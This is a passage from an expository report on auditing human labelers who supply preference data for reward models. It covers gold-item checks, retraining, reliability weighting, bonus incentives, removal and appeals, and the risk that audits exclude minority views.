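Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested this with the same labelers on three similar sets of comparisons, starting from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0. The labels raised the score by 0.4 points when labelers saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also saw model-written notes on the task and what a good answer should contain, and by 3.2 points when they had the full rules and tools. Models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be noise, but the 3.2-point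 gain probably isn't.

The tools seem to have worked best when people used them. In a separate comparison, filtering by language models alone improved the reward model by only 0.1 points. But several of the benchmarks reward correct facts, mathematics or code, where looking things up or running a program helps, so the experiment provides much less evidence about whether AI help improves judgments of taste, such as which reply to a grieving user is kinder.

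When labelers use AI, a gold score measures the tool as much as the person. Suppose the permitted chatbot is right on 90% of gold items. A labeler who always copies it scores 90%, and one who catches half of its mistakes and adds none of her own scores 95%. Telling them apart would take about 150 ordinary gold items. But on items that the chatbot gets wrong, the copier scores zero and the checker 50%. The checker would get five of these in a row wrong only about 3% of the time, so five are usually enough to distinguish the two.

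To find these items, researchers can run the permitted tools on the whole gold pool and, where a tool disagrees with the answer key, have experts confirm that the tool is wrong. They have to repeat this whenever a tool changes. If an upgrade raises the chatbot's accuracy on gold items from 90% to 97%, a labeler who copies its answers scores seven points higher although her work is no better, and many of the items that would have exposed her no longer do, because the chatbot now answers them correctly.

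## What happens after a labeler fails

A labeler who fails a check may have been careless or unlucky, or may have read the instructions differently from the person who wrote the answer key. In the earlier example of a weekly test for 40 labelers, about half of those who failed were good labelers. An auditor should therefore start with responses that are easy to reverse, such as more checks, feedback and retraining. The auditor needs stronger evidence for more serious responses, such as giving a labeler's work less weight, withholding a bonus, removing the labeler or discarding her past labels.

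### More checks and feedback

After one bad score, the auditor can give the labeler more gold items and ask a researcher to review her recent work. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed system from six Polish research institutions' project to build a family of language models. Senior reviewers spot-checked every batch of preference labels and had a set response to each warning sign.

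| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent or unjustified ratings | Give feedback or ask the labeler to explain |
| Heavy use of codes that mark an answer as unusable | Check for formatting or model problems, and reassign the work if necessary |
| Different labels on similar prompts | Look for a misunderstanding or a gap in the guidelines |
| Unusually many skipped items | Check the difficulty of the items and the labeler's workload |
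| Borderline cases involving bias, invented facts or current events | Pass them to the ethics lead or language experts |

Three of the five responses on this list involve checking whether the items, the guidelines or the workload were at fault, and none involves removing the labeler. These checks make sense because one badly written guideline can cause many careful labelers to fail.

Feedback should be about specific errors. A labeler who hears only that she scored 70% doesn't know what to change, but she can learn from seeing that she chose an answer with a dangerous dose in its last line. If the example was a gold item, the auditor then has to retire it. Stiennon and colleagues avoided having to retire gold items by showing labelers the shared items on which they had disagreed. But showing disagreements on close pairs may teach labelers to predict their colleagues' choices, so the best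 examples are pairs where one answer breaks a written instruction or gets a fact wrong.

### Evidence that retraining works

Before the main work began in the Polish project, labelers rated and ranked 100 samples that experts had also labeled. Each labeler received an individual report, and the group discussed mistakes and difficult cases. Only those who agreed with the experts often enough could continue. Kocoń and colleagues don't report scores from before and after the feedback. Removing the other labelers would also have raised the group's average even if nobody had learned anything.

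The better measurements come from tasks with definite answers. In the face-outlining experiment described earlier, labelers who saw the correct answers to some items scored about two points higher than those who didn't. In the project where workers outlined parts of photographs, everyone passed inspection after two rounds of feedback, but there was no comparison group, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

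A labeler who fails a check sometimes needs better information more than correction. In the reward-model experiment by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, the same labelers produced much more useful labels when they had full guidelines and could look things up. The researchers didn't follow people who had failed a check, but their result suggests that an auditor should ask what guidance and information a labeler had before concluding that she is the problem.

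Comparing scores from before and after retraining can also mislead. Suppose a labeler who is really 85% accurate has an unlucky week and misses 11 of 42 gold items, for a score of 74%. Even if she learns nothing from retraining, her expected score on the next test is 85%. The auditor would see a gain of 11 points and might credit the retraining for what is only regression to the mean.

A team can avoid this error by choosing half of the failing labelers at random for immediate retraining and retraining the rest two weeks later. Scores that were low because of bad luck will recover equally in both groups, so any difference between the groups is more likely to come from the retraining. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 75% to 80%, the team needs about 1,100 gold answers from each group. With ten labelers in each group, each answering ten gold items a day, this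 would take about 11 working days.

### Giving a labeler's work less weight

A labeler can keep working while her labels count for less in training. Ghafouri and colleagues propose multiplying each labeler's contribution to the reward model's training error by a reliability score. They would base the score on four kinds of consistency, including whether she gives the same answer on a later day and when the wording changes. Her weight depends on how the auditor combines the four measures. If she scores 0.9 on three and 0.5 on the fourth, averaging gives her a weight of 0.8, while taking the lowest score gives 0.5.

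*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates labelers' reliability without gold items, using comparisons that several people have labeled. Its method alternates between estimating the likely answer to each comparison, with reliable labelers given more influence, and re-estimating each labeler's reliability from how often she gave the likely answer. In a simple version with two options and independent errors, one labeler who is right 85% of the time has slightly more influence than two labelers together who are each right 70% of the time.

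The method also gives less weight to comparisons on which labelers disagree, though an evenly split comparison still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues report better results than standard training methods. But their method both chooses the labels and weights the comparisons, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from trusting some labelers less.

They also say that reliability scores won't unfairly penalize people who label many ambiguous comparisons. This is doubtful, because their formula has no term for difficulty. If careful people split 60 to 40 on a pair, a careful labeler will often give the less popular answer, which lowers her score. Newcomers are also at risk, because a few unusual answers can greatly change a score based on a short record.

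### Why a bonus pulls effort toward the pass mark

A company can withhold a bonus from a labeler who fails, without changing her base pay or her past labels. In the paper that reports the Prolific experiment, Liu and colleagues model how such a bonus affects effort. The company in their model pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the labeler's estimated effort on n gold items clears a pass mark. She knows the rule and chooses the level of effort that best balances expected pay against the burden of working carefully.

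If a labeler's effort were fixed above the pass mark, her chance of missing the bonus would shrink exponentially with the number of gold items, n. But a labeler who is almost certain to pass can relax a little and hardly reduce her chance of a bonus. She will keep relaxing until saving more effort isn't worth the further drop in that chance, which leaves her just above the pass mark.

To prevent this, the company has to set the pass mark just below the effort it wants. The labeler then always has some chance of failing through bad luck, even if she works exactly as hard as the company hoped. Liu and colleagues measure this uncertainty by the variance of the pass-or-fail result, which is P(1 − P) if P is her chance of passing. They prove that a suitable contract can make the variance shrink in proportion to

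1 / √(n log n)

and that no contract that keeps her at the desired effort can guarantee a faster rate.

The bell curve helps explain the formula. Let x be the number of standard errors between the labeler's expected score and the pass mark, and φ(x) the height of the curve at that point. A little more accuracy raises her chance of passing at a rate proportional to √n × φ(x). For her to stay at the desired effort, this rate has to match the burden of the extra effort, so φ(x) must shrink like 1/√n as the test gets longer, and x can grow only like √(log n). Her chance of failing is roughly φ(x)/x, so it shrinks like 1/√(n log n).

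Suppose the bonus is $100, each percentage point of accuracy costs the labeler $1 in effort, and the company wants 85% accuracy. The table uses the bell-curve approximation.

| Gold items | Pass mark that keeps her at 85% | Her chance of missing the bonus | Her chance if the mark stayed at 72% and her effort did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 72% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 77% | 1.4% | 0.01% |
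| 400 | 81% | 0.6% | Practically zero |

If the company kept the pass mark at 72% and raised the number of gold items from 25 to 400, the labeler would do best to let her accuracy fall to about 77%. In this model, more checking lowers her accuracy unless the company also raises the pass mark.

The theorem assumes that the labeler dislikes risk, that she finds extra effort more burdensome the harder she already works, and that she behaves the same way on gold items as on the rest of her work. It also assumes that the company gains less from each further improvement in quality and that pay stays within limits. If the labeler didn't mind risk, a single gold item would be enough, because the company could offer her a gamble with the right average payoff. Liu, Wang and colleagues had earlier modeled a labeler who chooses her effort strategically, and the newer theorem covers a wider range of tests.

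### The threshold experiment

Hata and colleagues tested whether people do only enough to reach a pass mark. They asked 1,134 Mechanical Turk workers to decide whether short descriptions of parts of photographs were correct. Each task contained 58 descriptions, including three attention checks, and took about four minutes. A worker's rating was the share of her last 30 attention checks she answered correctly.

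The researchers randomly assigned people to a pass mark of either 96%, which allowed one mistake in 30 checks, or 70%, which allowed eight. Half of each group could see their rating and the pass mark. The others learned only whether the researchers had accepted each task. Anyone below the mark could have a task accepted by answering all three of its checks correctly.

| Pass mark | Rating and pass mark visible | People who completed a task | Average rating |
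|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Yes | 267 | 95.2% |
| 96% | No | 267 | 94.2% |
| 70% | Yes | 300 | 93.6% |
| 70% | No | 300 | 93.3% |

Neither the pass mark nor its visibility had a significant effect on accuracy among people who did more than five tasks. People who knew that 70% was enough still averaged almost 94%. The pass mark did affect who stayed. In the group that could see a 96% mark, 200 of the 267 people stopped working once their rating fell below it.

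Luck also partly determined who fell below the strict mark. Someone with a true accuracy of 95% would miss at least two of 30 checks, and so fall below the mark, about 45% of the time. In the group with the visible 70% mark, almost everyone kept working after falling below it, and many brought their ratings back above 96%. The strict mark probably drove away some people who would have recovered in the same way.

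These results count against the idea that people always do the minimum, but they don't refute the theorem. The workers spent only about four seconds on each description, and the checks were obvious, such as a sailboat label on a picture of a woman in a white dress, so relaxing would have saved them little. They also had a reason to be careful because rejected work hurts a worker's record on Mechanical Turk. A preference labeler can save several minutes by skimming two long answers, so a bonus with a low pass mark is riskier for preference labeling.

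### Whether removal improves the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues dismissed their lowest-performing labelers during the summary project. But filtering the collected labels generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, though including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding labels from people with lower agreement rates didn't help either. The researchers report these results briefly and without figures, so we don't know how large the effects were.

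One likely explanation is that noisy labels still contain information. Suppose 40 labelers each do the same amount of work. Thirty-six judge every comparison carefully, and the other four judge some and guess on the rest. The table shows how many fully careful labelers would provide as much information about close pairs as this pool does. It treats the reward model as if it simply averaged the labels.

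| Share that the four judge carefully | Keep everyone equally | Give the four less weight | Remove the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38.4 | 38.6 | 36 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 37.0 | 36 |
| 20% | 33.9 | 36.2 | 36 |
| 0% | 32.4 | 36.0 | 36 |

The second column is 40 times the square of the pool's average share of careful judgments. The third sets each person's weight to her own share of careful judgments, which makes it the sum of everyone's squared shares. Removing the four helps only if they guess on more than about half of the comparisons. Reducing their weight is never worse than removing them, as long as the auditor can accurately estimate how often they judge carefully.

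Labelers in the summary project were probably on the right side of that line. If a fully careful person would agree with a researcher 73% of the time, even the lowest agreement rate, about 65%, corresponds to careful judgment on about 65% of comparisons. That rate came from the hardest comparisons, where the researchers did no better, so some of these labelers may have been fully careful. The team had also already dismissed its worst labelers, so filtering would have helped less.

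How the researchers tested the reward models may also have affected the results. The validation labels came from the labelers, so if a poor labeler had a consistent habit and her labels were also in the validation set, a reward model could gain accuracy by learning that habit.

Filtering makes more sense for test data, where a wrong label directly distorts the measurement and fewer labels are needed. Stiennon and colleagues filtered their test labels by confidence, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* similarly used only the stronger preferences to test its models. In that study, people who repeated comparisons after three days preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time if slightly better.

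Systematic errors are a better reason to remove a labeler than random ones, since more data won't average them out. If four of the 40 labelers always choose the longer answer, removing them cuts that answer's share of wins from 55% to 50% on pairs where the other labelers split evenly. This may be why removing the very worst labelers during a campaign can be reasonable even when filtering by agreement afterwards isn't.

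Recent work offers little direct evidence on the effects of removing labelers. Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the most inconsistent labelers changed many majority verdicts about harm, but this doesn't show that the verdicts improved. A team can test the effect of removal by training one reward model with a doubtful group's labels and another without them, then comparing both against choices that researchers have discussed. It should also train a third model with the same number of labels removed at random, to separate the effect of who made the labels from the effect of having fewer.

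### How far back to discard

After a labeler is removed, someone still has to decide what to do with her existing labels. Sometimes all of them should be discarded. In *I'm Not Mad*, Jiang, Bosselut and colleagues (2021) had people judge which machine-written inferences about everyday events were plausible. They discarded the work of people who had ticked every option, or none, on all of the hundreds of tasks they had done. These people had never done the job, so there were no good labels from an earlier period to keep.

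A labeler who started well and then got worse presents a harder choice. The cumulative-sum test gives a starting point, the last time her total stood at zero. To see how uncertain that date is, the auditor can

1. add up the test's points from the estimated date to the alarm, without resetting the total;
2. repeat the sum from each earlier date; and
3. treat every date whose sum is within two points of the best one as plausible.

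A difference of two points means her answers would be about seven times less likely if the decline had begun on that date. For a labeler whose accuracy fell from 85% to 70%, the sum typically drops by two points over the last 33 or so gold items before the true change. At ten gold items a day, those items span a little over three days, so about 660 comparisons may come from before or after the decline began.

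An auditor can use ordinary labels to date some changes much more precisely. If a labeler used to choose the longer answer 55% of the time and now does so 90% of the time, every comparison she makes is evidence of when the change happened, so the auditor can usually locate it to within a few dozen comparisons. Login times or a new software version may also help.

How to treat labels from the doubtful days depends on what went wrong. If she began guessing more often, her labels still contain some information, so the auditor can keep those from the doubtful days and give later ones less weight. If she began copying a chatbot or always choosing the longer answer, her errors are biased in one direction, and it is safer to discard all her labels from the earliest date the problem could plausibly have started. Having colleagues relabel the 660 doubtful comparisons would take a little over three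 working days of one person's time. A researcher could need to check more than 100 of them just to tell 85% accuracy from 70%, so relabeling may be simpler.

An alarm alone shouldn't trigger any of this, because false alarms are common in a large pool and acting on them automatically would keep throwing away good work. The team should also mark labels as excluded instead of deleting them, so it can restore them if the alarm was false.

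Discarding labels doesn't undo training that has already used them. Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on all the labels they had collected. With this approach, excluded labels stop affecting the reward model the next time the team trains it, but a policy trained with the earlier reward model may keep the behavior it learned. If the bad labels were numerous and systematic, the team may need to return to an earlier version of the policy.

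Published accounts often give little detail about why labels were excluded. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports excluding 151 of 972 judgments, or about 16%, for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. A separate count for each reason would be more informative, because an incomplete pair may result from a software fault, while a failed check reflects on the labeler.

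### Wrong flags, unpaid work and appeals

Audits will flag some labelers wrongly, so a labeler needs a way to contest a flag. She needs to know which kind of check she failed, see some examples, and have someone who didn't make the first decision review the case. The team can show her gold items that it is about to retire, which keeps the rest of the pool secret. It can also decide whether to pay her separately from whether to use her labels, since someone who worked honestly has spent the time even if her labels are unusable. Hata and colleagues designed their recovery rule partly to ensure fair pay.

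Large labeling platforms have reserved much broader powers. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports on an essay by Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who has interviewed platform workers for six years. According to Posada, the terms of Outlier, a Scale AI platform, let the company withhold payments during an investigation and close an account without notice and for any reason. He found the same wording in the 2021 terms of Remotasks, another Scale platform. When Remotasks left Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in 2024, Scale said it had given three weeks' notice, but later acknowledged that workers in Kenya had never received it because of operational errors.

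Platforms have to deal with cheating. Liu and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier and said that people had tried to scam the system, then complained when they lost their accounts and pay. One anonymous post can't show how common this is, but a fair appeal would have to distinguish such cases from mistakes.

A labeler can't easily appeal without seeing the evidence. CNA's *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports that the advocacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier in four European countries in October 2026. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. They also allege that four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data and got no answer. The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally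 surveils AI-training workers* reports that Scale called the claims unfounded. The company said it discloses its practices, workers consent to them, and it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud and pay people accurately. It added that workers on certain projects choose to turn on a separate tool that records their time and screen activity.

Several lawsuits concern pay. In *McKinney v. Scale AI*, the plaintiff says Scale promised him $25 an hour and paid only a fraction of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025) reports that the suit also alleges that workers who questioned their pay on the company's Slack abruptly lost access. Scale and the other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses. They deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent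 contractors. The settlement had preliminary court approval but no final ruling as of November 17, 2026, according to Infobae. A separate suit in Texas accuses Mercor, another platform, of monitoring workers' screens and deducting hours before paying them.

Two lawsuits allege payment rules that could encourage the behavior auditors look for. A 2025 suit against Scale alleges that workers were paid nothing for time beyond a set limit on each task, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*. Scale said its teams work hard to ensure fair pay. The Los Angeles Times reports a similar suit against Surge AI over unpaid training and near-impossible time limits. Surge didn't respond to the newspaper. Neither suit establishes how often platforms remove people for failing quality checks, or how many of those decisions are wrong.

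Bonuses can have the same effect. CNA reports that a researcher who studied Outlier for two years told Reuters it had offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. If each task took ten minutes, as WebGPT's comparisons did, doing 200 carefully would take about 33 hours. An auditor who finds many labelers skimming should therefore check how the company pays them before removing anyone.

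## Whether audits narrow the range of judgments

When an auditor removes a labeler, the data loses her opinions along with her mistakes. This does little harm if she was guessing. But some labelers fail audits because they read carefully and disagreed with the answer key, and removing them makes labelers seem to agree more than they do.

### How gold items can remove a minority

Suppose a user asks whether to move a frail parent into a care home against the parent's wishes. One answer prioritizes the parent's safety, and the other the parent's right to choose. If the researchers prefer the second answer and make this comparison a gold item, a labeler who cares more about safety will fail it even if she reads both answers carefully.

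Suppose 80% of labelers belong to group A, which shares the researchers' values, and 20% belong to group B, which doesn't. The auditor tests everyone on 50 gold items, of which 35 are clear and 15 depend on values. Group A gives the gold answer 90% of the time on both kinds. Group B gives it 90% of the time on clear items and 30% of the time on those that depend on values.

| Labeler | Correct on 35 clear items | Correct on 15 value-laden items | Total |
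|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, group A | 31.5 | 13.5 | 45 |
| Careful, group B | 31.5 | 4.5 | 36 |
| Group A, guesses half the time | 24.5 | 10.5 | 35 |

The careful labeler from group B has almost the same number of correct answers as the half-time guesser, so an auditor who sees only totals can't tell them apart. If the auditor removes everyone with fewer than 40 correct answers, she removes about 1% of group A and 92% of group B. Group B then makes up about 2% of the remaining labelers.

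On a contested comparison, group A's preferred answer wins 78% of labels before the removals and about 89% afterwards, and its lead in the reward model grows from 1.3 points to 2.1. If group A is more evenly split, the winner can change. For example, an answer preferred by 55% of group A and 10% of group B gets 46% of labels before the removals and 54% afterwards.

The damage depends on how many of the 50 gold items are value-laden:

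| Value-laden items | Group B removed | Group B's share of the pool afterwards | Labels for group A's preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 78% |
| 5 | 13% | 18% | 79% |
| 10 | 57% | 10% | 84% |
| 15 | 92% | 2% | 89% |

Five value-laden items do little harm in one test, but the harm adds up over the many tests of a long campaign. If the auditor gives ten such tests, with new items each time, and removes anyone who fails once, she will remove about 76% of group B and 9% of group A.

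### Labelers who leave or adapt

Dissent can also decline without the auditor removing anyone. In the threshold experiment on Mechanical Turk, most of the people who could see a strict pass mark stopped working once they fell below it. A labeler who keeps failing value-laden items may likewise quit, and the records will show only ordinary turnover. If 10% of group A and 40% of group B leave, group B shrinks to 14% of the pool, and group A's preferred answer gets 81% of labels.

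Other labelers may stay and learn to guess what the researchers want. If everyone in group B starts answering contested comparisons as group A would, group A's preferred answer gets 90% of labels. That is slightly more than after the removals, even though group B still makes up 20% of the pool. Hiding the gold items may make this worse, because a labeler who can't tell which comparisons are tests has to give the expected answer on all comparisons.

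Researchers also pass on their views when they help labelers. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the instructions for InstructGPT's labelers and answered their questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledge that they were training the model partly on their own preferences. Some of this help is necessary, because labelers need to know what the instructions mean. But when a labeler asks which of two reasonable values should take priority, the answer becomes an informal rule for everyone in the room.

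### What filtering did to ratings of harm

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a pool's judgments change when researchers keep only its more consistent members. They looked for inconsistency in two datasets. One was PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' answers, sometimes scoring the same answer more than once. The filtering results come from the other, which *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes.

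Li and colleagues had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 requests to a chatbot. The scale ran from 0 for a harmless request, such as one about the weather in Seattle, to 100 for one about trafficking children. For requests in between, raters were to use their own values and judgment. To study disagreement, the researchers designed 64% of the requests to fall near the middle of the scale.

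Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person:

1. Three language models sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. The researchers kept only the theme labels on which all three models agreed.
2. For each theme in which a person had rated at least five requests, the researchers calculated the variance of her ratings.
3. They divided this by the average variance of equally large groups drawn at random from all her ratings.

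A ratio of 1 means that a person's ratings within a theme vary as much as their ratings of unrelated requests. The researchers took a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences. They then split the people at the median and compared the two halves.

The more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.19 points higher on average. Across individuals, the correlation between the inconsistency ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five people and taking a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 requests, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11.

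According to the paper's summary, filtering out inconsistent labelers shifts average ratings by over 13 points and flips 18.6% of majority verdicts. Both figures seem to overstate the effect. The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the consistent and inconsistent halves of the labelers. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by about 6.6 points. The 18.6% probably comes from adding two counts of flipped verdicts, 17 and 11, which make 28 of 150 requests, or 18.7%. Keeping only the consistent half flipped 17, or about 11%.

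Some of those flips could also be chance, because so many of the requests were borderline. If 52 of 100 people call a request harmful, a random half of the 100 will have the opposite majority more than a quarter of the time. A fair test would compare the 17 flips with the number produced by dropping random halves of the pool. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap in average ratings, which was highly statistically significant.

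### Noise removed, or people removed

Ghafouri and colleagues think the filter mostly removes noise. They found many cases of people contradicting themselves. One person in PRISM scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, one person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When two requests meant the same thing, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs.

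These contradictions are good evidence that some ratings don't reflect a settled view, although the PluriHarms figure is based on three pairs of requests that one researcher judged equivalent. But the filter used variation within themes instead of these contradictions, and a careful person can have good reasons for that variation. She might give 5 to a question about how locks work and 90 to a request for help picking a neighbor's lock quietly. Another person might rate anything to do with burglary at about 90. The second person will tend to have a lower inconsistency ratio, although the first paid more attention to what each user asked.

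The other interpretation is that the filter removed people who judge requests case by case or are more tolerant of borderline ones. This would also explain why the remaining people gave higher ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistent half's lower ratings aren't ordinary noise, because noise should have no direction. But on a scale with two ends, carelessness pulls ratings toward the middle. Someone who guesses at random from 0 to 100 half the time will average 70 on a request that careful people rate 90, and 30 on one they rate 10. Whether her overall average is too high or too low depends on the mix of requests.

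Several tests could help separate the two readings:

| Test | Result if the filter removed noise | Result if it removed people with different views |
|---|---|---|
| Have the dropped people rate the same requests again later | Ratings change a lot | Ratings stay similar |
| Compare their ratings of harmless requests with everyone else's | Higher, because guesses pull them toward the middle | About the same or lower |
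| Filter by contradictions on exact repeats instead of variation within themes | Average harm ratings still rise | The rise shrinks or disappears |
| Ask them to explain their ratings | Few relevant reasons | Reasons that fit the ratings |

Researchers could run the comparison of harmless requests on the existing data, but the others require new ratings or reasons. Until someone runs these comparisons, the PluriHarms results show that filtering by consistency changes the verdicts, but not that it improves them.

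### Screening by agreement with researchers

InstructGPT offers a limited counterexample. Ouyang and colleagues chose their main labelers partly by how often they agreed with the researchers about which content was sensitive and which answers were better, with a soft cutoff of 75% for each. This selection should have produced a uniform group, yet the screened labelers agreed with one another less often than the unscreened ones did, by 4.7 points. If the reported margins of 1.5 and 1.3 points are standard errors, that gap is about 2.4 times its standard error, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation.

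Ouyang and colleagues also screened for variety. They asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech, and tried to assemble a team that covered many of them. A high agreement rate among unscreened labelers doesn't show that they held similar values, since they may have shared a shortcut or received easier comparisons. A test at entry also can't show how repeated checks affect a pool of labelers over several months.

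The researchers also divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the omitted group 69.6% of the time. This gap of 2.8 percentage points suggests that losing an ordinary mix of labelers only slightly reduces accuracy in predicting their choices. Losing everyone who holds a particular view could reduce it more, because no one left in the pool would express that view.

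Most InstructGPT comparisons went to only one labeler. Ouyang and colleagues note that collecting several labels per comparison would have helped them find where people disagree. They also suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers may want to give that group's labelers more weight. Developers can't do this if an audit has already removed those labelers.

### Settling disagreements by discussion

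Some teams resolve disagreements before they record a final label. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) describe building Chinese-language datasets for training and testing reward models. They employed 29 full-time labelers, all with bachelor's degrees, who compared three answers at a time.

Two labelers first worked independently and had to reach 90% agreement. When they differed, they discussed the case to reach a consensus based on the guidelines "rather than personal judgment." If they couldn't agree, the case went to the team that delivered the data, then to the operations team, and finally to the developers. Reviewers from the delivery and operations teams each checked 30% of the work. Hidden items in their queues tested the reviewers against answers the teams had settled by consensus.

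Having labelers discuss their disagreements can improve labels when one answer contains a mistake that only one of them noticed. On matters of values, however, it can narrow the data more than removing labelers does. In the earlier example, 78% of labels on a contested comparison favor group A's preferred answer, so two random labelers disagree about 34% of the time. If the guidelines lead every such pair to choose group A's answer, that answer gets 95% of final labels, even though everyone in group B is still working. If discussions favored each side equally often, the share would stay at 78%.

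Some disagreement survived in the Cheems data because different people compared overlapping sets of answers. By the researchers' measure, people's judgments conflicted with the final rankings about 20% of the time on prompts from public datasets and 22% on instructions from real users. When preferences formed a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, software treated the answers as tied. This avoids declaring a false winner, but it makes answers that divide people sharply look the same as answers that everyone finds equally good.

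A team can keep the benefits of discussion by saving each labeler's independent answer alongside the consensus. The auditor can then see which disagreements the labelers resolved by finding an error and which by applying a guideline to a difference in values.

### Whether checks exclude some groups more than others

Attention checks that have nothing to do with values could still exclude some groups more often than others. A labeler working in her second language might misread an unusual instruction, and one using a small screen might not notice it. Not every check has this effect. Li and colleagues gave 202 candidates a test of English literacy and reading comprehension, and all of them passed. But this was an easy test for people who had already joined a survey site, so it is weak evidence about hidden gold items in a long campaign.

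Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether 14 personal traits, including race, age, education and politics, predicted the inconsistency ratio. They found only small effects and concluded that a team couldn't use traits to screen out inconsistent people. But a filter based on the ratio could still affect some groups more than others. Women's ratios were 0.044 higher than other people's on average, about half the typical difference between individuals. If that difference is real, and women make up half the pool, a cut at the median would remove roughly 60% of women and 40% of everyone else. The difference may well be due to chance, because even if none of the 14 traits were related to the ratio, at least one would show an effect this strong more often than not. The analysis included only 97 people, too few to tell whether the difference is real.

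Comparing pass rates by group is therefore a sensible safeguard, but it works best for large differences. In the earlier example, a pool of 40 would lose seven or eight of its eight group B labelers and probably none of the 32 in group A, which any auditor should notice. But she would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 95% and 90%.

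She also needs to know which group each labeler belongs to. Ouyang and colleagues could not legally hire labelers by demographic criteria. They learned about labelers' backgrounds from a voluntary, anonymous survey, which 19 people answered. Such a survey can describe the pool as a whole, but because it is anonymous, nobody can match its answers to individual labelers' test results.

Equal pass rates don't guarantee that an audit preserves the range of views, either. In PluriHarms, people who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower harm ratings, while people who had experienced more toxic behavior online tended to give higher ones. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. So an audit could remove most of the raters who give low harm ratings while leaving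 the proportions of men and women, or liberals and conservatives, almost unchanged.

### Keeping value-laden items out of the gold pool

The most direct safeguard is to use only clear items as gold items. If the auditor in the example tests everyone on the 35 clear items and removes anyone who gets fewer than 28 right, she loses about 2% of each group.

Promoting comparisons to gold automatically would undermine this safeguard. If three matching labels are enough, almost half the contested comparisons in the example will qualify. Selecting comparisons by a reward model's certainty is safer at first, because a 78% preference should rank well below a 99% one. But if the audit removes group B and the developer retrains the reward model, the preference rises to 89%, and the contested comparisons rank higher among the candidates for the next round of gold.

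A better rule is to have ten trusted labelers from each group answer every candidate item independently, and to keep only the items on which at least eight in each group give the gold answer. At the accuracy rates in the example, this keeps about 86% of clear items and fewer than one in 600 value-laden ones. The rule works only if the researchers know which groups are likely to disagree. It also fills the gold pool with easy items, so the auditor needs other checks on how carefully labelers judge close pairs.

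### Telling dissent from carelessness

The auditor can combine a labeler's consistency on hidden repeats with her agreement on gold:

| | Usually gives the gold answer | Often gives a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Usually repeats her own choices** | Probably careful | May hold different values, have misread the instructions or follow a fixed shortcut |
| **Often changes her choices** | May be careful on easy items but have no settled view on close pairs | Probably careless or confused |

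The top right-hand cell needs the most attention. An auditor who relied on gold items alone would remove everyone in that column, including careful dissenters. She can tell these labelers apart by checking which gold items they missed. A dissenter should miss mainly value-laden items, while someone following a shortcut will miss the counter-cue items. Asking for written reasons also helps, because a labeler who misunderstood an instruction will often reveal it in her explanation.

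Consistency is a limited test of honest disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of two labelers, one who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will reliably repeat their choices, and neither has made a mistake. They disagree about what the question means rather than about the answers, so the remedy is to clarify the instructions or ask about the two qualities separately. The researchers recommend interviewing 10 to 20 labelers about how they interpret the criteria, but only for important datasets because interviews are expensive.

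Repeating items is cheaper. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that 5% repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 campaign. They say 15 to 20 repeats per person are enough to estimate consistency reliably, which seems optimistic. If a labeler makes the same choice on 16 of 20 repeats, the 95% Wilson interval for her true consistency rate is 58% to 92%. That range covers everyone from near-guessers to very steady labelers, so 20 repeats can justify a closer look at someone's work but not removing them.

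Auditors can also check whether a labeler's earlier answers help predict when she will disagree with the majority. They should if she has stable values, but won't if she is guessing. Li and colleagues found that tailoring models to individuals improved predictions of their harm ratings, which suggests that part of the disagreement in PluriHarms was systematic. Labelers who take shortcuts are predictable too, so this test can rule out guessing but can't show that a labeler is sincere.

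### Comparing labels with and without removed labelers

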